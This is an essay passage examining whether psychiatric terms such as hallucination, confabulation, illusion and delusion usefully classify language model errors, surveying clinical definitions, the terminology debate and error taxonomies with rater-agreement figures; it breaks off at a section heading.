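# Do clinical categories of misperception usefully classify language model errors?

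## What the clinical terms mean and how to test them on models

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a passage is likely to continue. The text nearly always reads well, but some of it is false. A model may cite an article that doesn't exist, or summarise a report and include a figure that isn't in it. Programs that transcribe speech or describe pictures make similar errors because they use a similar text generator.

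Engineers call these errors hallucinations, a term psychiatry used long before they did. Some psychiatrists and computer scientists prefer confabulation, and researchers have recently applied illusion and delusion to models. The four terms have different meanings in psychiatry. For example, a doctor who writes "illusion" rather than "hallucination" in a patient's notes is recording that the patient misperceived something that was really there. To judge whether the terms also distinguish model errors by cause, outward signs or remedy, we first need to know what they mean for patients.

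### The four clinical terms

Jean-Étienne Esquirol, an early nineteenth-century French psychiatrist, made hallucination a psychiatric term. Doctors had previously spoken of visions, but that word suited only sight, and Esquirol wanted one word for all the senses. On his account, people hallucinate when they have a "thorough conviction of the perception of a sensation" although no external object has reached their senses. Telles-Correia, Moreira and Gonçalves (2015), in *Hallucinations and related concepts*, stress the conviction in this definition. Esquirol held that such patients believe they are perceiving something but are not, which contradicts the familiar formula "perception without an object" that people often credit to him.

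*To be or not to be hallucinating* (2023) quotes the glossary of the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, which defines a hallucination as a "perception-like experience with the clarity and impact of a true perception" that occurs without stimulation of the relevant sense organ. In the manual, the term does not ordinarily cover what people see and hear in dreams, while falling asleep or on waking. In an account in *Do delusions have and give meaning?* (2021), a patient driving home from work began to hear many low voices inside the head, like a radio between stations, and the voices became clearer over time.

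The DSM-5 treats an illusion as the misperception or misinterpretation of a real external stimulus. Esquirol held that in a hallucination the brain gives substance to remembered images without help from the senses, whereas in an illusion the nerve endings are active but the sensation is wrong. *Dr. Sigmond on Hallucinations*, a nineteenth-century article that follows Esquirol, gives the example of a sufferer who sees a huge black cat by the fireside as a beautiful woman. In *Hallucinations*, a present-day clinical guide, Barisas, Speed and Sedlak describe someone who mistakes a crack in the floor for a snake. Perception scientists also apply the word to healthy people, as when two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends.

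De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe confabulations as false memories that fill gaps. People who confabulate don't intend to deceive and typically believe what they are saying. Doctors see confabulation most in severe memory loss, as in dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, an amnesia that usually follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. For instance, a patient who has spent a month on the ward might, when asked about yesterday, describe a day at the office that really happened years before. Researchers disagree about the cause, but several theories involve a failure to check a memory once it has come to mind.

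A delusion is an error of belief. The DSM-5 glossary, reproduced in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (2015), defines it as a false belief, based on a wrong inference about external reality, that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. The glossary excludes beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture. The later DSM-5-TR defines delusions more briefly as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *I was trying to save the world* (2025), a study of meditators, points out that this wording could cover many religious beliefs and conspiracy theories. The driver who heard voices also had delusions, including the belief that colleagues could read the driver's thoughts.

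| Term | Is there a stimulus? | Where the fault lies | How firmly the person holds the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | No | Perception | Usually with the force of real perception |
| Illusion | Yes, and the person misperceives it | Perception | Varies; a second look may dispel it |
| Confabulation | Not relevant | Memory | Usually sincere |
| Delusion | Not relevant | Belief | Fixed, even against proof |

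The presence of a stimulus distinguishes hallucination from illusion, but it doesn't help identify confabulation or delusion, since a patient whose senses work normally can have either. The firmness column is awkward because firmness comes in degrees and is central only to the definition of delusion.

### How the models produce text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a passage, the model scores every token on the list by how well it would continue the passage. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities (a step called sampling), adds it to the passage and repeats the process. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

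A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. If token i has the score sᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens on the list. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and Canberra scores 2, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0, with everything else too low to matter. At a temperature of 1 the three probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the model names the wrong city one time in three. At 0.5 the rate of wrong answers falls to about 13 per cent, and at 2 it rises to nearly half. The model's knowledge is the same throughout.

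Some errors come and go when the user repeats the question. Others return nearly every time, because the wrong token has by far the highest score. That difference is probably the closest thing in a model to a patient's conviction, though it is a difference in word probabilities and need not involve belief.

The scores draw on two sources of information: the model's stored knowledge and the context. During training, engineers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. The stored knowledge is what the parameters retain of that text. The context is the text supplied for the current task, including the question, the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. Errors can come from either source. If the training text contained a falsehood, the model may repeat it. De Boer and colleagues do not count that as confabulation,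 because the model is misinformed. If the training text had nothing on the point, the loop still produces a plausible continuation. The stored knowledge may also override a correct answer in the context.

The basic loop doesn't compare the text with the world. Many current systems add checks, such as generating several pages of reasoning before an answer or searching the web, but the same loop produces the reasoning and the search queries.

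Speech recognisers and vision models add an encoder in front of the text generator. The encoder converts a recording or picture into long lists of numbers. The text generator, which engineers call a decoder in these systems, chooses each token based on those numbers and the text so far. OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, works this way. De Boer and colleagues explain that when the recording is silent, faint or noisy, Whisper still generates the sequence of tokens that its training makes most likely.

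If a model has an encoder, one can at least ask, as a clinician would, whether there was a stimulus. A text-only model has nothing that functions as a sense organ. De Boer and colleagues therefore find "hallucination" more fitting for speech recognisers, as an analogy of function rather than experience, and think "confabulation" better describes chatbots' errors.

Researchers use several techniques to study these errors. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages in the model's context, so the model doesn't have to answer from stored knowledge alone. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, to find out whether they carry certain information, such as whether a statement is true. Steering changes the activations during the run, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers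 to them. It is one way to check for a cause, since a probe alone can show only a correlation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few active features, out of many thousands, that researchers hope to interpret one at a time.

### Three tests for a category

Philosophers use the term natural kind for a grouping that reflects the structure of the world and not just the interests of the people who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives jade as an example of a grouping that is not a natural kind. Jade is two minerals, though many people would suppose it is one. A jeweller may reliably tell jade from glass, but a chemical fact about one piece of jade may not be true of the next.

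Symptoms have no single defining property, unlike chemical elements, which are defined by the number of protons in the nucleus. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that a kind can be real without such a property. He used the term "homeostatic property cluster" for properties that often occur together, plus the mechanisms that keep bringing them together. Biological species are the standard example. Members of a species share their features imperfectly, and interbreeding holds the cluster together. Evolution should produce populations halfway between two species, so a definition that left no room for them would mislead biologists.

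Boyd was answering the philosopher Ian Hacking, who held that people, not nature, create such loose families. Boyd replied that people may have drawn up the list of properties, but the family's unity is causal if a mechanism explains why those properties occur together. How closely a definition must match the world depends on how people use the term. Biologists use "gene" to explain and predict things, so they have to fit its definition to what they find. Boyd compares this with "fish fork", whose definition can be largely arbitrary.

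Kendler, Zachar and Craver (2010), in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?*, applied this to psychiatry. They reject the idea that disorders have essences, because disorders have many causes and fuzzy edges. They also reject the idea that culture alone defines disorders, because it leaves out the bodily mechanisms by which doctors could recognise the same disorder in different societies. They find a third view implicit in the DSM, that disorders are practical kinds, meaning classes that are useful whether or not their members share a cause. They favour a version of Boyd's clusters, in which mechanisms at several levels reinforce one another and produce a disorder's typical features. They were writing about whole disorders, whereas hallucination and delusion are symptoms, but their reasoning applies to symptoms easily enough. It yields three tests for any clinical term proposed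 for use on a model.

Reliable sorting comes first, because without it the others cannot start. Two people who look at the same faulty output, with the same definitions to hand, should put it in the same category. Researchers usually correct for lucky agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. Raters who agree on 80 per cent of cases when chance would give 60 have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between luck and perfection. Psychiatry has put a great deal of work into this test. *The third wave of biological psychiatry* (2013) describes the DSM-IV, the manual's previous edition, as agnostic about causes and intent on a reliable scheme of diagnosis, and then asks what its criteria actually measure.

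The test of distinct cause, which jade fails, requires errors in a category to share a mechanism that errors outside it lack. This is hard to apply because, as Craver, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, convention plays some part in deciding when two mechanisms are of the same kind and where one ends and another begins. Depending on how broadly we describe the cause, all language model errors share one, next-token prediction, or no two do. The sensible solution is to change one part of a model and see which errors disappear. If the change removes one category of error and leaves another alone, the two differ in cause in a sense that matters.

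A category has predictive use if it helps an engineer predict which detector will catch an error, or decide whether to try retrieval or a lower temperature. It might do this before anyone has found the mechanism behind the error. The philosopher Slater, whose view the encyclopedia also sets out, holds that a cluster of properties is good for inference because it is stable, and that what causes the stability matters less. If a term sorts errors reliably but fails the other two tests, people can go on using it, but they should not expect it to guide repairs.

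### Disputes within psychiatry

Psychiatry's own categories would not clearly pass all of these tests. On cause, Telles-Correia and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are a mixed group of symptoms, found in many disorders and some healthy states, and that no cause necessarily produces them. On predictive use, they note that the drugs that relieve hallucinations in psychosis also relieve delusions. The distinction therefore doesn't help in choosing a drug, though it may matter a good deal in talking therapy.

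Clinical cases can also be hard to sort into these categories. *Symptomatology of Insanity*, an old review of psychiatric lectures, reports an early complaint that some cases Esquirol classed as illusions were almost identical to hallucinations. The line between hallucination and delusion is no clearer. *Hallucinations and Delusions as Low-Quality Attributions* (2021) gives the example of a patient who says that God is speaking. Hearing a voice sounds like perception, but it is unclear what in the voice makes the patient identify it as God's. Some patients say their voices are more like their own thoughts than like sounds, according to *Studying Hallucinations Within the NIMH RDoC Framework* (2014). In *Thinking about hallucinations*, Wilkinson, Green and colleagues (2021) describe a proposal to replace the boundary between hearing voices and having alien thoughts with a spectrum from loud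 thoughts to audible voices.

*Questions on the Definition of Hallucinations* reports a 2024 survey of 136 schizophrenia experts, not all of whom answered every item. The DSM-5 requires hallucinations to have the full force of normal perception, but about 80 per cent of respondents agreed that they may lack it. Only 11 per cent thought the manual's definition was good as it stands, and only 28 per cent wanted to replace it with a proposed broader definition, under which an internal event counts as a hallucination if the person is convinced that it is real.

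Pseudohallucination is an example of a category that sorts experiences badly, because psychiatrists have defined it in conflicting ways. The German psychiatrist Hagen introduced the word in 1868 for experiences that a doctor might confuse with true hallucinations, such as the images people see as they fall asleep. Karl Jaspers, whose account is still the most widespread, used it for experiences that lack the solidity of real perception, appear in the mind rather than in outside space, and to some extent obey the will. Eugen Bleuler used it for experiences that have full sensory clarity and appear where a real object would be, but that the person knows to be false. The two definitions are nearly opposite on clarity and location. The DSM-IV mentioned the term as a possible symptom of conversion disorder, and the DSM-5 omits it. Barisas and colleagues keep it, in a sense close to Jaspers's.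 *Occurrence and phenomenology of hallucinations in the general population* (2022), a large online survey, used a questionnaire that left out pseudohallucinations because their definitions varied so much.

How a case is classified depends on which author's criterion is used. The driver heard the voices inside the head, which counts against calling them hallucinations under Jaspers's criterion. Under Bleuler's, the classification would depend on whether the driver knew they were unreal. Nicolai, who published a description of his apparitions in 1799, understood all along that they were not there, so they are good candidates for Bleuler's category. Jaspers's classification would depend on how solid the figures looked and whether they appeared to stand in the room.

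Engineers who borrow these words are bound to inherit some of this confusion. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes a sentence from silence and gives it a low confidence score. Someone who treats the low score as a stand-in for insight could call the result a pseudohallucination in Bleuler's sense, while Jaspers's criterion can't be applied to a machine because it depends on inner and outer space. Two raters who disagreed about that sentence might both be applying a respectable clinical definition correctly. The clinical words may therefore fit model errors poorly partly because their clinical definitions conflict, and low agreement among raters is weak evidence against the comparison unless raters agree more when they apply the same words to patients.

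## Psychiatrists' objections to the word "hallucination"

Engineers borrowed the word without these disputes in mind, and first used it for something they wanted software to do, which was to invent visual detail. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, trace an early use to computer vision in 2000 and to super-resolution, in which software sharpens a small, blurred picture by generating pixels that the camera never recorded. Related programs filled in missing parts of a photograph or produced whole images.

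Engineers began using the word as a criticism when they applied it to programs whose output had to match an input. A captioning program, for example, might mention an object that wasn't in the picture. The translation researchers Koehn and Knowles noted in 2017 that a system's output could be "quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". These uses kept some of the clinical meaning, because nothing in the picture or source sentence corresponded to the output. A chatbot that answers a factual question from stored knowledge has no such input to check against. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the word still spread to chatbots' factual errors, and to medicine, law and other fields where Maleki and colleagues had found hardly any earlier definitions.

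In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, the language researchers Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) did give a reason for borrowing the word. They described a hallucination as an unreal perception that feels real, and argued that fluent but unsupported text is similarly hard to spot at first glance. But a clinical hallucination fools the person having it, whereas unsupported text fools the reader, as a forged letter could just as easily do.

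### Models have no senses

In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs Aarhus University's Center for Humanities Computing, objected in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* to the word "hallucination" for AI errors. According to the center's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, they consider the word imprecise and potentially stigmatising. Maleki and colleagues report that the two consider it imprecise because AI has no sensory perception and its errors come from data and prompts rather than from the absence of a stimulus.

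Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, make the same case at more length. They argue that saying a model hallucinates implies that it perceives things, which to them means being consciously aware of a sensory input. They see no evidence of such awareness. In their view, the model makes things up rather than seeing something that isn't there. Benning (2023), in *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, adds that none of these errors results from misperceiving the user's prompt.

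This is surely right about experience, but it is an objection only to using the word literally. Engineers also call a computer's storage "memory", and few people take that to mean that computers recall the past as humans do. Benning's addition goes too far, because a model summarising a report may alter a figure that is in its context, which is an error in handling the input.

The objection is stronger if the word leads engineers to the wrong remedy. An engineer who thinks of a chatbot's error as a fault of perception might try to improve the input by wording the question more clearly. That can help if the question was ambiguous, but it won't supply a fact the model never learned.

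### "Confabulation" and the left hemisphere

Smith and colleagues prefer the term "confabulation". They concede that "hallucination" is better known and more evocative, but they argue that "confabulation" fits the way models build text from learned patterns and context, and that it doesn't imply consciousness.

They note that confabulation and a lack of awareness of one's own deficits both often accompany damage to the right hemisphere of the brain. Drawing on the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, they describe the left hemisphere, when it has to manage without the right, as literal, fond of order and unrealistically optimistic about itself. They suggest that a language model is like this unchecked left hemisphere, and that a person who reviews its output plays the role of the right. In future, they add, several specialised models might check one another as connected brain regions do.

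The analogy gives engineers little guidance. A human reviewer can catch errors of any origin, including falsehoods the model copied from its training text, so the success of human review wouldn't show that models resemble left hemispheres. Smith and colleagues also think the false details likely arise because the output is probabilistic. This could explain errors that come and go when the user repeats a question, but not errors where the wrong token has the highest score.

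They also apply a stricter standard to "hallucination" than to "confabulation". If a model can't hallucinate because it has no senses, it is hard to see how it can confabulate without a past to misremember. De Boer and colleagues point out that language models lack episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through, which is typically what is impaired in patients who confabulate. These patients usually believe their stories, so "confabulation" suggests an inner life about as strongly as "hallucination" does.

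The term has caught on anyway. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted it in its generative AI profile, a guide to managing the technology's risks. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) observe in *Confabulation* that papers on language processing commonly use it interchangeably with "hallucination".

Sui and colleagues tried to give "confabulation" a distinct meaning. They defined it as an impulse to make a coherent story out of the available information, even when there isn't enough of it, so they expected false responses to be more story-like than true ones. They tested this on three collections of dialogue with a classifier that scores how story-like a text is from 0 to 1.

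| Collection | Who produced the false responses | Mean score, false responses | Mean score, true responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| BEGIN | People and models | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The differences are in the expected direction, but scores within each group typically varied by 0.14 to 0.19 around the mean, so the groups overlap heavily and the score would make a poor detector. The gap almost disappears in HaluEval, the only collection whose false responses all came from a model. The experiment mostly shows that people's writing becomes more like a story when they stray from their sources.

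### One word for many errors

Østergaard and Nielbo also want more specific labels because, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's summary, these could help people understand how the errors arise. "Hallucination" is loosely defined. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases and found 333 definitions of AI hallucination, some of them contradictory. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 researchers who had written papers on hallucination. Twenty-three wanted to keep it separate from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

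Østergaard and Nielbo suggest replacing "hallucination" with "non sequitur" or "hasty generalization". Both terms describe bad inferences, so they fit an answer whose conclusion is too strong for its evidence, but not an invented journal article, which isn't a conclusion from anything the user can inspect.

In *ChatGPT: these are not hallucinations – they're fabrications and falsifications*, Emsley (2023) was troubled by articles that ChatGPT had invented. Emsley, who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, was using ChatGPT to plan a study of how antipsychotic drugs change the brain. The chatbot suggested looking at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and supplied five supporting references when asked. One was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could not trace three of the other four, and their identification numbers led to unrelated papers. When Emsley asked ChatGPT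 to check one of the incorrect references, it responded with an apology and a new reference, which was also incorrect. A third attempt failed too. ChatGPT also misreported the contents of genuine papers, including Emsley's own.

Emsley took the terms "fabrication" and "falsification" from the US Office of Research Integrity, which deals with scientific misconduct. Fabrication means making up data or results, and falsification means changing or omitting them so that the record is inaccurate. Raters can use a library catalogue to check which term applies to a reference. Emsley cites a study of 115 references in medical articles that ChatGPT had generated, in which researchers judged 47 per cent fabricated, 46 per cent authentic but inaccurate, and 7 per cent authentic and accurate. Those figures are for ChatGPT in 2023, but the same method can be used to sort references from other versions.

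This is a better start on sorting errors reliably than any of the clinical words, though some cases are hard to classify. In another study that Emsley cites, 21 of 35 citations combined pieces of several real papers. Such a citation could be called either a fabrication or a falsification of the papers it draws on. The two terms also do not identify a cause, since a model might invent a title and garble a real one by the same process.

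"Fabrication" has some support among researchers. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues in which about 40 per cent of respondents preferred it. People who prefer the term may still disagree about which errors it covers. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and divide it into subtypes.

### Stigma

The argument about stigma is that people now hear the name of a psychiatric symptom mostly as a product defect, and that some of their contempt for the defect may attach to patients. Østergaard and Nielbo worry particularly about schizophrenia. The linguist Annette Gerstenberg, whose paper was announced in the University of Potsdam's *Towards a critical examination of the term hallucination* (2025), also calls the AI use potentially stigmatising. More recently, the Psychological Society of South Africa's *When AI Meets Schizophrenia* (2026),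 written for World Schizophrenia Awareness Day, reminded readers that hallucinations are a real and often devastating symptom.

Calling AI errors "hallucinations" could plausibly stigmatise people who hallucinate, but proponents of this objection have offered little evidence of harm. In *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"*, Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) call the term stigmatising to these people, and to AI systems as well, but cite no measurements. Maleki and colleagues mention a 46 per cent rise over a year in Dictionary.com searches for "hallucinate". This shows that people met the word more often, but it doesn't show that they thought worse of patients, and familiarity might even make the word less frightening. Researchers could test whether the word increases stigma by giving two groups the same news story about a chatbot's mistakes, with "hallucination" in one version and "fabrication"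 in the other, then asking how willing readers would be to work with someone who hears voices.

The stigma "hallucination" causes patients could be a reason to rename the category, but it has no bearing on whether the category classifies errors well. "Confabulation" is a doubtful replacement because it is also a symptom. Benning, who recommends it partly to spare people who hallucinate, lists harmful alcohol use and neurocognitive disorders among its causes. People with dementia or alcohol-related amnesia face prejudice too. Sui and colleagues call the word more neutral and cite Emsley in support, although Emsley offered it only for those who assume there was no malicious intent.

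### The suggestion of a mind

Hatem and colleagues proposed "confabulation" in a letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine*, responding to an article by the physician Teva Brender. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really 'hallucinate'?* reports that Brender agreed people should abandon "hallucination" but objected that "confabulation" also made the software sound alive. Hatem and colleagues accepted the point and switched to "AI misinformation". That term doesn't imply a mind, but it is less specific, because it covers every false statement a model produces, including those it learned from its training data.

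Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, call such terms mental metaphors because they borrow from human perception, action and cognition to describe a chatbot's mistakes. The description also covers non-psychiatric words such as "fabrication", which in the misconduct rules that Emsley quotes is something a dishonest researcher does.

Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) proposed the bluntest alternative, "bullshit", on the grounds that a model has neither sense impressions nor beliefs in the ordinary sense. A year later the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater defended the word in *Ethics and Information Technology*. They use it as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Scientific American's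 *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* bases its argument on the fact that nothing in token-by-token prediction checks whether the result is true.

The word "bullshit" avoids a misleading implication of "hallucination", that a model normally perceives the world accurately and only sometimes fails to. A model produces right and wrong answers by the same process. But "bullshit" therefore applies to correct answers as much as to false ones, so it can't classify errors or separate an invented reference from a misreported one. The argument for the word also fits the basic prediction loop better than it fits systems that search for documents and compare their answers with them. The *Scientific American* article also questions whether the outputs connect to any internal representation at all, which is an empirical matter that researchers can investigate with probes and steering.

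Frankfurt's definition of "bullshit" also raises a problem about minds, because someone who is indifferent to the truth is usually someone who could have cared about it. One can take "indifferent" to mean only that truth plays no part in the process, but then the word no longer carries the reproach that distinguishes "bullshit" from "unverified text".

Much of this dispute is about how the word affects the public. The concern in Undark is that psychological language encourages people to think AI works much as brains do, and Smith and colleagues hope that more accurate terms will "build trust and drive adoption". Researchers could test these predictions by showing people the same wrong answer under different labels, then recording how far they trust the next answer and whether they blame the user, the company or the machine. None of the papers by Smith and colleagues, Hatem and colleagues,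 or Emsley reports such an experiment. Until someone shows that the label affects trust or blame, its supposed effect on the public is a weak reason for preferring one word to another.

### A psychiatric defence of the comparison

De Boer and colleagues, who work in psychiatric research, agree that models perceive nothing but still find the clinical comparison useful. They see a likeness in observable behaviour, because people and models both fill gaps with something coherent, but they call the underlying mechanisms "fundamentally different". In one theory, for example, people hallucinate voices because the brain fails to mark inner speech as its own, whereas a speech recogniser has no inner speech.

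On this account, the brain and a speech recogniser both predict from poor evidence. According to predictive processing, a family of theories in neuroscience, the brain combines expectations with sensory input, giving more weight to whichever seems more reliable, and hallucinations arise when expectations get too much weight. De Boer and colleagues cite a finding that the odds of auditory hallucinations rise by a factor of about 1.02 for each decibel of hearing loss, and so double at around 35 decibels. Speech recognisers also produce more invented text when the signal is weak. De Boer and colleagues claim only that learned regularities take over in both when the evidence runs out, not that a recogniser performs the brain's calculation.

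"Confabulation" in chatbots and "hallucination" in speech recognisers have the same cause at one level, since both systems work by next-token prediction. But the chatbot's errors come from missing stored knowledge, and the speech recogniser's from an unclear recording. An engineer could show this difference experimentally, since a cleaner recording should cure the speech recogniser's errors and an added document should cure the chatbot's. The remedies that de Boer and colleagues list follow this pattern, with better signal processing for speech recognisers and retrieval for chatbots, although lower temperature appears on both lists.

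But nobody needs psychiatry to think of cleaning up a system's audio input. Nor is psychiatry needed for the techniques that de Boer and colleagues compare with therapy. Patients who hear voices learn to ask whether what they hear makes sense and whether others hear it too, and de Boer and colleagues liken this to having a model re-examine its answer or having several models criticise one another. Engineers already use both techniques.

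A clinical vocabulary would be more useful if it separated different errors made by the same system. De Boer and colleagues mostly assign the words by type of system, and treat even the question about how many animals Moses took on the ark as a prompt for confabulation. Their exception for falsehoods learned from training data is hard to apply. They give "Explain why vaccines cause autism" as an example of a prompt that invites confabulation, but that falsehood is widespread online. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell whether a chatbot that goes along with it is filling a gap to suit the question or repeating what it learned.

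## Sorting errors against the source text and against the facts

Language researchers mostly avoid this problem by comparing the model's output with something a rater can look up, such as the document it had to summarise or an encyclopedia. This lets them sort errors without asking how the errors arose.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied programs that summarise a BBC news article in one sentence. They used "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the article doesn't support, and called it intrinsic if it misuses material from the article and extrinsic if it adds material that isn't there. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won a party vote to stand for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A program that called Khan a "former London mayor" made an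 intrinsic error, because the article mentions both Khan and the office but not that he had held it. A program that gave Goldsmith the first name Nigel made an extrinsic error.

The survey by Ji and colleagues defines the categories slightly differently. Intrinsic errors contradict the source, and extrinsic errors are claims that can't be verified from it. The two sets of definitions usually classify an error the same way, but they differ on the Khan error. The article neither supports nor contradicts the claim that Khan was once mayor, so a rater who follows Ji and colleagues should call that error extrinsic.

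For an example on which both versions agree, suppose a model has to summarise this paragraph:

> The Eiffel Tower opened in Paris in 1889 as the entrance to a world's fair. The city planned to take it down in 1909 but kept it because it made a good radio mast.

| Summary sentence | Compared with the paragraph | Compared with the world | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower outlived the fair because it was useful for radio. | Supported | True | Correct |
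| The Eiffel Tower opened in 1909. | Contradicted | False | Intrinsic error |
| The Eiffel Tower, which is made of iron, opened in 1889. | Material not mentioned | True | Extrinsic but true |
| The Eiffel Tower, which is made of steel, opened in 1889. | Material not mentioned | False | Extrinsic and false |

A rater can sort the first two sentences using only the paragraph, but has to look up what the tower is made of to tell the iron sentence from the steel one.

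Maynez and colleagues ran four programs on 500 articles and had three raters mark each summary. Between 73 and 79 per cent of the programs' summaries contained unsupported material. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63 to 72 per cent of summaries and intrinsic errors in 17 to 20 per cent. More than 90 per cent of the extrinsic errors were false, although the standard was a little strict, because a summary counted as true only if all three raters judged it true.

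The raters also marked the summaries that BBC journalists had written for the same articles, and found extrinsic material in 73 per cent of them. The journalists had written these summaries as introductions, so they often included true facts that the rest of the article left out. By this measure, the journalists "hallucinated" more often than any of the four programs. "Extrinsic" therefore covers ordinary use of background knowledge as well as invention. The programs may also have learned to add extrinsic material from their training examples, which were summaries of this kind.

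### Faithfulness and factuality

A 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues bases two classes of error on the two comparisons in the table. A faithfulness error departs from the input or instructions, or contradicts another part of the output. A factuality error is a false claim about the world. If the paragraph misprinted the opening date as 1899, a summary that repeated the misprint would be faithful but false, while one that gave the correct date, 1889, would be true but unfaithful.

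Chatbots often answer without any source text, and the original definition would make everything in those answers extrinsic. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, deals with this by using the training data as the source. It classes an output as extrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it, and as intrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the input.

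Bang and colleagues illustrate this with questions about the Olympics. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers that the latest Summer Games were in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that was false, but it isn't a hallucination under their definition, because it matches the model's training data. If the model instead answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the error is extrinsic. In another case, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" makes an intrinsic error, even though the Games were held there.

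This definition makes sense, because a model can't know about events after its training. But it is hard to apply, since outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues assume that the data include Wikipedia, generate questions from Wikipedia pages and count wrong answers as hallucinations. In practice this is much like an ordinary quiz on facts that haven't changed. Their other method, asking about things they have made up, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, fits the definition better because any details the model gives can't have come from its training data.

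The change also moves some errors from one label to the other. Intrinsic errors in *HalluLens* include statements that the input doesn't support, so the iron sentence, which Maynez and colleagues would call extrinsic, could count as intrinsic there.

### Finer categories

Later classifications subdivide these classes. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of programs for detecting errors, builds on Huang and colleagues' scheme to define eleven categories.

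| Class | What is wrong | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Doesn't follow the instructions | Wrong type of task; unmet requirement, such as length or format |
| Faithfulness | Doesn't match the input | Contradiction; baseless information; omission |
| Faithfulness | Doesn't hold together | Self-contradiction; incoherent structure |
| Factuality | Contradicts known facts | Recall error; inference error |
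| Factuality | Can't be traced to any fact | Fabricated entity; fictional attribution |

The last two categories distinguish inventing a thing from inventing a claim about a real thing. An answer that says turquoise seas get their color from an underwater crystal network called the Sapphire Lattice contains a fabricated entity. A made-up quotation from a real politician would be a fictional attribution.

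Specialised schemes divide errors more finely. *HalluPeer* (2026), which covers errors in AI-written reviews of scientific papers, starts with nine broad categories and subdivides them twice. "Number" includes "year discrepancy", which includes "citation year substitution". But more categories don't guarantee that every error fits one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of answers based on documents, applied an existing scheme sentence by sentence and still had to put some errors under "miscellaneous".

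### Do raters agree?

Raters agree most when they only have to say whether an answer is wrong. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic questions and answers, Cohen's kappa between experts and reviewers was 0.92 for whether an answer contained an error, 0.86 for its broad type and 0.80 for its fine type. Maynez and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a similar statistic for three or more raters, and found 0.88 to 0.91 for whether a summary was true, but 0.67 to 0.73 for whether its words were faithful, intrinsic or extrinsic. The lower scores still show good agreement, and are better than one might expect given how easily the definitions shift.

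The figures for *HAD* are weaker than they look. Xu and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 81 per cent of cases. But the annotators, who were the researchers themselves, only judged whether an error that another model had inserted on request matched its intended category, rather than choosing among eleven categories. About 66 per cent of the items passed. If those are the items that both annotators accepted, chance would produce agreement on roughly 63 per cent, and kappa is a little under 0.5.

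Agreement also falls when a label requires raters to judge what happened before the error. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) examines models that repair faulty software. Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 on errors in the repairs, but only 0.49 on errors in the model's understanding of the fault. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers teams of AI agents doing industrial tasks, a language model acting as judge agreed fairly well with human raters on errors that could be judged from one step of the record, with kappas of at least 0.595. For errors of logic or reference, which depend on several steps, kappa was at most 0.211. According to the paper, this is because two qualified reviewers may reasonably disagree about whether a claim is a fabrication or a bad inference. Clinical terms would require them to make a similar distinction.

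### One label, several causes

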